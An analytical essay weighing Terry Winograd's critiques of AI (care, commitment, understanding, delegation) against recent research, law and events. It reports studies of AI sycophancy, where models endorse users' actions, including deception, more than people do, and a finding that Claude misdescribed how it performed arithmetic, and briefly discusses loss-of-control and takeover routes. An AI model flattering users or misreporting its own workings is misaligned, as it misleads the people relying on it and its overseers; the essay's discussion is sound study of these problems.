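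Some of Heidegger's present-day followers accept that LLMs capture context but object to how they do it. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) examines attention, the mechanism that sets how much each word bears on another. The model turns the words into lists of numbers, multiplies the lists together, and gives more weight to the pairs with higher scores. Dreyfus had said that computers could not capture context. The paper argues that attention does capture it, but by calculating what is relevant, whereas a person would care about it. This concedes a large part of the original argument. If a model that calculates relevance picks out the councilmen as reliably as a person does, the difference between calculating and caring has to show up somewhere else.

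A defender of the 1986 view can still point to skills that people rarely put into words, such as using a hammer by feel. It is less clear how much of such skills a model can learn from text.

### Intelligent behavior and commitment

The book's claim that machines cannot exhibit intelligent behavior has failed. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

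Finding a proof is more open-ended than the narrow formal domains, like chess, in which Winograd had always allowed that programs could do well. A chess program has a fixed board and a short list of legal moves, while someone looking for a proof has to decide which ideas are worth pursuing. Mathematicians had been looking for this one for more than 150 years. The same kind of model can also explain the proof to a beginner or draft a letter about it. One can still deny, as Winograd does, that such a model has a mind, but the sentence in the book was about behavior.

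Winograd and Flores's argument about commitment holds up better. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia heard the case of a passenger who had relied on wrong advice from the airline's chatbot about discounted fares for bereaved travelers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. Somebody had to be responsible for what the chatbot said, and the chatbot could not be, since it had no money or reputation to lose.

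This supports the view that a program does not make a promise by printing one. But that view depends partly on law and custom, which can change. A legislature could require software agents to hold funds and pay damages out of them, as companies do. Such an agent would be accountable in one sense, but Winograd would presumably say that it still did not care whether it kept its word.

### Do language models understand?

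Winograd thinks LLMs have "no real understanding or intention" and often promote the illusion that they do, according to the abstract of his February 2026 Stanford talk, which Jellinek (2026) passed on to a mailing list in *HCI Seminar 2/20, Terry Winograd, Stanford, What's up with AI?*. He does not see this as a reason to avoid them, and told The Almanac that AI is "tremendously useful in an operational sense", but that it is difficult to tell where it is good from where it only appears to be.

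The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad has made the most careful case for Winograd's side. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese dictionary can look up a word, then look up the words in its definition, and go on forever without learning what any of them refers to. Some words have to connect to things directly, through the senses and action. In *Language Writ Large* (2025), Harnad argues that ChatGPT lacks this connection and so does not understand. He also admits that he is surprised by how much it can do. He suspects that language on such a scale has constraints of its own that help the model.

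Others think such arguments assume what they set out to prove. The linguist Emily Bender helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrot" for systems that produce likely strings of words without understanding them. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) reports her debate with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who had seen "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, objects that if human thought takes place in a neural network, it is also a matter of probabilities. A critic who says that a network only matches patterns must therefore explain what else people do.

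In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic instead examined a model's internal activity. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". They found that, before the model wrote any of the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit", the word it later used to end the line. When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it usually wrote a line that led up to "green".

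The model had chosen "rabbit" as the last word of the line in advance and wrote toward it, which is more than the parrot comparison would suggest. Engineers trained the model to predict the next word, but that does not settle what it learned to do. Harnad's point still holds, because planning to use the word "rabbit" does not make the model acquainted with rabbits.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) draws attention to the 1986 book's discussion of "accidental representation", in which "some observer after the fact", not the designer, describes a system in terms of what it represents. The "rabbit" activity fits this well, since no engineer put it there and researchers named it later. The paper concludes that the meaning of a computation comes from the people who use it, and that computation alone cannot amount to understanding. But neuroscientists are also observers after the fact when they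 say what a group of brain cells represents, and nobody concludes from this that the person understands nothing. Winograd therefore needs some further difference between people and machines, and he proposes that it is care.

### Whether anything could count against the claim about care

Kind words from an LLM would not show that anything mattered to it, because it has learned from millions of examples of people expressing concern and would produce such expressions either way. What it says about itself is no better as evidence. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added two numbers, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but they found a quite different method in its internal workings.

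Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, defines psychologism as the view that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems might behave identically in every possible situation, yet only one of them be intelligent. Perhaps care also depends on internal processing, in which case researchers would have to look there for evidence of it. But the definition on Winograd's slides does not specify what they should look for.

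If people care, and people are physical systems, as Winograd believes, then there must be a physical difference between systems that care and those that don't. He has not said what it is. "Life with intrinsic uncertainty" is a hint, since a living thing can come to harm and an LLM apparently cannot. But it is unclear whether a robot that had to find its own power and avoid damage to keep running would qualify, or whether it would have to be alive in Maturana's sense. A clear answer would make his claim falsifiable.

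Other versions of the claim could be refuted by how machines perform. Haugeland argued from the case of natural language, which he thought a machine could not understand unless things mattered to it. If this was a forecast of how well machines without such concerns would talk, it was badly wrong. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) draws on Heidegger to argue that LLMs make things up because of their structure, which imitates the relations found in language with no stake in a world. That explanation would be in doubt if developers largely fixed the problem without giving the models anything like care. In mathematics, they can already keep errors out of finished proofs by using Lean, a program that also lacks care but rejects every false step.

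Winograd could drop the forecasts and keep the rest of his critique. A frightened patient may want a nurse who is actually worried about her, even if a machine would say the same things sooner. Whether she is right to want that is a question about what people value, and improving the machine's performance will not answer it.

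## What he fears from AI and what he proposes

If nothing matters to a computer, letting it make a decision removes care from that decision, however well the program works. Winograd therefore worries more about people handing control to machines than about what machines will do to people. In 2017 he told strategy+business that three old myths had come back: robots would take our jobs, robotic sex would replace intimacy, and AI would take over. He thought the third pointed to a real danger, which came from people giving control to systems that lack human judgment rather than from "malevolent computers". People were doing this because it was efficient, and because "we've decided we're not going to bother".

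His example was a bank that lets an algorithm decide who gets a loan. The only human considerations in the decision are those that someone built in beforehand. If an applicant's income fell last year because she was nursing her mother, she could explain this to a loan officer, but the program may have no place for her explanation, so it would go unheard even though nobody at the bank chose to ignore it.

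Winograd's example is less one-sided than he makes it. Loan officers have also turned people down because of their race, and an auditor can test a formula for racial bias more easily than they can test a person's private judgment. Bringing back a person to review the program's decisions helps only if that person has time to think about the case and authority to overrule the program. An employee who approves two hundred of its recommendations a day has neither. But Winograd is right that somebody should be able to hear a reason nobody foresaw and act on it.

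### Jobs

Winograd's view of AI's effect on jobs has changed, though it is hard to say by how much. In spring 2017 strategy+business reported, in the journalist's words rather than his, that he dismissed the fear of robots taking jobs as simple Luddism. Later that year he told The Outline that AI was contributing to huge problems for society, partly because robotics would "change the whole employment picture". By October 2025 he listed income disparity first among his concerns. In his slides for a talk that month, he quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who expects rich people to use AI to replace workers and most people to end up poorer.

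He went further in his profile in The Almanac, part of a series on local people. The journalists did the interviews in the summer of 2026, according to Mountain View Voice's *Humans in the age of AI* (2026). Discussing Elon Musk's forecast that work will be optional and money irrelevant in ten to twenty years, Winograd says replacing workers could bring either universal prosperity or "destabilizing unemployment". He thinks major social unrest is very likely in the next couple of decades, with computers playing a part.

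Perhaps in 2017 he was rejecting only the idea that robots take jobs by themselves. He would still reject that, since he holds that businesses decide whom to replace. On this view, governments can respond to job losses by taxing profits or strengthening unions, without changing the technology.

### The talk for the Topos Institute

Winograd set out his fears most fully in *What's up with AI*, a talk for the Topos Institute in Berkeley on October 30, 2025. He begins with the hype about AI as savior or apocalypse, "the boosters vs. the doomers", and complains that this speculation distracts from problems people already face. Winograd calls himself "neither a doomer nor a booster" in the abstract that Jellinek circulated for a later talk of the same title.

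In his slides, Winograd calls AI "an accelerant" of these problems, not their cause. His example for lost trust is a faked photograph of John Kerry beside the actress Jane Fonda, which circulated during Kerry's 2004 presidential campaign. Making a convincing fake took some skill then, but apps such as OpenAI's Sora have since let anyone make a fake video. Winograd quotes a former OpenAI employee who defended releasing Sora, even if it helped destroy people's shared sense of reality, because somebody else would otherwise have released it. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the first chatbot, ELIZA, in 1966, had heard the same excuse from AI researchers and called it "morally bankrupt". Winograd includes the passage in his spare slides.

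The word "accelerant" fits his next concern less well. He describes Emma, a four-year-old who was given a cuddly toy called Grem with a chatbot inside. Emma tells all her toys that she loves them, but Grem replied that it loved her too. At bedtime she told her mother that Grem would live with them forever. Children have always talked to their toys, but a toy that answers and flatters them is new.

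AI models flatter adults too. Winograd cites an analysis published that month which found AI models "50% more sycophantic than humans". He does not name it, but the figure and the month match *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The researchers compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 50% more often, even when the users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a live model. Those who got the flattering version became more certain they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

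This is the best evidence for anything on Winograd's list. The experiments measured people's intentions soon after a conversation, so they don't show how many friendships actually suffer. But they also found that people like the flattery, which gives a reason to expect the problem to persist, because a company that trains its models on what people like will tend to produce more of it.

Winograd also lists the "depersonalization of violence". He groups autonomous weapons with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed in 1983. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which Winograd led from 1987 to 1990, campaigned against the shield. The software engineer David Parnas, one of its best-known critics, argued that nobody could write software reliable enough for the job. That argument is of limited use against autonomous weapons, because some of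 them may work very well. Winograd's worry about delegation applies even to reliable weapons, because a weapon that picks its own targets removes the person who would have had to decide to kill.

The last item is nihilism, for which Winograd relies on B. Scot Rousse, a philosopher at Berkeley and the Topos Institute. Rousse describes young people with a queasy sense that nothing is worth doing, which gets worse when AI can do things for them. The slides give no figures for this, and it would be hard to separate the effect of AI from that of rents, phones or the climate. In The Almanac, Winograd nevertheless describes a similar concern as "the big threat", which is that people will become like machines because they are used to dealing with machines.

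### Superintelligence and the present

Many people share Winograd's complaint that long-term fears draw attention away from present harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in a 2025 PNAS paper. They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants, who saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

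Winograd's complaint, then, looks wrong as a claim about the general public. He could reply that he meant legislators and journalists, whose time is limited, and an experiment with headlines does not test that. His other argument does not depend on distraction. He told The Almanac that people talk about where AI will go in the future and what to do in the meantime, but "we always live in the meantime".

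In 2017 Winograd put Musk's warnings at the "clickbait" end of the debate. In 2026 he explained that he was calm because machines "don't have armies to go out and do things", so what they take over depends on what people let them take over.

This is true of machines acting alone, but his own slides on autonomous weapons show one way it could stop being reassuring. If an army lets software choose its targets, the software has something like an army. A capable system could also do harm without soldiers if it had access to computer networks and could persuade or pay people to act for it.

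Another, slower route is close to Winograd's own fear. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, takes up computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that people who leave more and more work to AI will lose the knowledge needed to run their own civilization. Russell compares them to passengers on a cruise ship run by machines. Nobody forces them to stay aboard, but after a generation or two none of them can sail the ship. "What you let them take over" suggests a choice people can keep making, but Russell's point is that they may lose the ability to reverse it. Winograd quotes a similar warning from Minsky in 1970: "Once the computers got control, we might never get it back." Minsky also expected human-level AI within eight years, which may be why Winograd included the passage.

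The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, wants to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Winograd shows the institute's statement after a slide with three ways of dealing with a river: get out of the water, dam it, or go with the flow. His own proposals come next, under the heading "getting downstream and avoiding the rocks". The order suggests that the ban is his example of a dam and that he would rather steer AI's development, but the slides do not show whether he supports the ban.

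Winograd himself pointed out a weakness in steering. He told The Outline that people who are succeeding seldom want to change, so "you have to wait for breakdowns". His example was Facebook, which had to think more broadly about its algorithms only after the controversy over fake news in the 2016 election. Waiting may be good enough when a society can recover from the breakdown, but supporters of a ban fear one that would be irreversible.

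### Alignment and care

Alignment means trying to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. In his 2024 reply to Morozov, Winograd wrote that there is "no simple mechanism of alignment" to appeal to. He cited the anthropologist Arturo Escobar, who argues that conventional design favors a single global outlook and puts efficiency and growth ahead of cultural diversity and ecological health. In the Topos talk, Winograd called it naive to assume that there are general "human values" that anyone can articulate. He added that talking about values tempts people to define what matters once and for all and then optimize for that definition.

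One objection is that people disagree about values. The other is that even one person's written statement of her values would leave out part of what she cared about, and a machine that pursued the statement hard enough would sacrifice what was left out.

Rousse (2025) argues for the second objection in *Who cares about values?*, a seminar talk based on work with the mathematician David Spivak. In Rousse's account, people care about things before they formulate any values, which are summaries they draw up later. These summaries are useful for making plans and comparing options, but people forget that they are summaries and treat them as fixed targets. Rousse gives the example of Amazon, where the admirable value of customer satisfaction has led to dangerous or humiliating conditions for workers. *Culture in the Code* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from anthropology. Most people value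 honesty and some savings in the bank, but saying that anyone should optimize for them is a further step and a cultural choice.

Rousse and Spivak propose that designers start from care instead. In his 2026 paper, which thanks Winograd for conversations, Rousse breaks care down into four skills that people can practice or lose: letting themselves be struck by something that matters, putting it into words, committing themselves without guarantees, and coordinating with others through requests and promises. A designer can ask whether an AI system gives people chances to use these skills or takes those chances away. A program might help an employee work out what is bothering her about her job, or it might write the complaint for her. Rousse fears that a program that writes the complaint will keep her from finding out what she thinks.

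This gives Winograd's idea of care some practical content, but it still relies on values. Rousse admits that care in this sense is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their business too. He therefore adds that ethical care must respect accountability, autonomy, reciprocity and non-domination, which are general values stated explicitly. He could call the list provisional, but many alignment researchers would say the same of theirs.

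They have also been less naive than Winograd suggests. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord and colleagues (2024) wrote that values can guide a model only if people can understand them, judge the model's behavior by them and reconcile them with one another. They said they knew of no alignment work that dealt with these issues. CHAI's *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (2025) reports on an article by the writer Brian Christian, who traces how the field has moved from simple rewards toward relationships more like care. As Rousse retells it, engineers first coded behavior by hand, then designed rewards. Later they had systems learn from demonstrations, and then from people's choices between results, neither of which requires anyone to write the values down first.

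A model that learns from people's judgments can also learn to flatter them. If people prefer answers that take their side, training on their preferences will favor those answers, as the sycophancy study warns. Winograd's second objection therefore still applies when a model learns from preferences instead of written rules, because a preference can be just as poor a summary of what someone cares about.

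Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in the version published in January 2026, is a better reply. It relies mainly on describing good character and judgment, and it keeps absolute prohibitions to a short list. It also tells Claude that Anthropic expects to revise it as mistakes are found, so it does not claim to state what matters once and for all. But Anthropic still writes the constitution and decides when to change it, so Winograd's question about whose values these are remains. One answer is to involve more people. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* proposes an approach based on dialogue and mutual responsiveness to complement technical methods, which it still considers indispensable.

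Winograd himself is milder about guardrails, by which he means measures that stop a model from giving particular kinds of responses. Developers can add these bit by bit, and people who disagree about the good life may still agree that a chatbot should not encourage a suicide. Guardrails are worth having, but they will have gaps because, as Winograd pointed out in 1991, people who write rules fail to foresee many of the situations that arise.

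### Regulation, steering and leaving some work alone

Winograd's slides give two laws as examples of regulation. California's SB 53, of September 2025, requires leading AI companies to publish how they follow best practices and to report safety incidents, and it strengthens protections for whistleblowers. The European AI Act prohibits eight practices, including harmful manipulation, social scoring, emotion recognition at work, and scraping the internet or camera footage to build databases of faces. Several of these bans address the surveillance he lists among present harms.

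SB 53 is a more awkward example for him. He puts it forward as a strategy, but its drafters were thinking largely of catastrophic risks, including developers losing control of a model, and he regards such fears as a distraction. The law does suit his view that people learn from breakdowns, since a state that hears about small incidents may be able to act before a large one. Neither law does much about unemployment.

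Winograd relies on an old motto from his years in Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which he repeats in his reply to Morozov: technology may drive the future, but "it is up to us to do the steering". He would rather ask how things might be different than predict how they will turn out. He is less clear about who "us" is. In the same reply, he doubts that markets would steer AI well or that control by present governments would be an improvement. He then asks what political project could do it, calls this a far more difficult question, and does not answer it.

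His most definite advice, in The Almanac, is not to use AI where "human care is really what matters". If an activity gives people a feeling of meaning or value, he says, "don't give it to the computer". A parent can follow this advice when choosing how to spend an evening with her children, but a nurse usually can't follow it at work, because the hospital decides what she and the software do. Winograd says efficiency has a very high priority in such decisions.

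It can also be hard to tell which work involves care. Thomas Osborne, a Stanford physician in the same series of portraits, hopes that AI will relieve doctors of administrative drudgery. But on the Norwegian ward that Winograd wrote about in 1987, checking the medicine records looked like drudgery too, and the nurses told each other how the children were while they did it.
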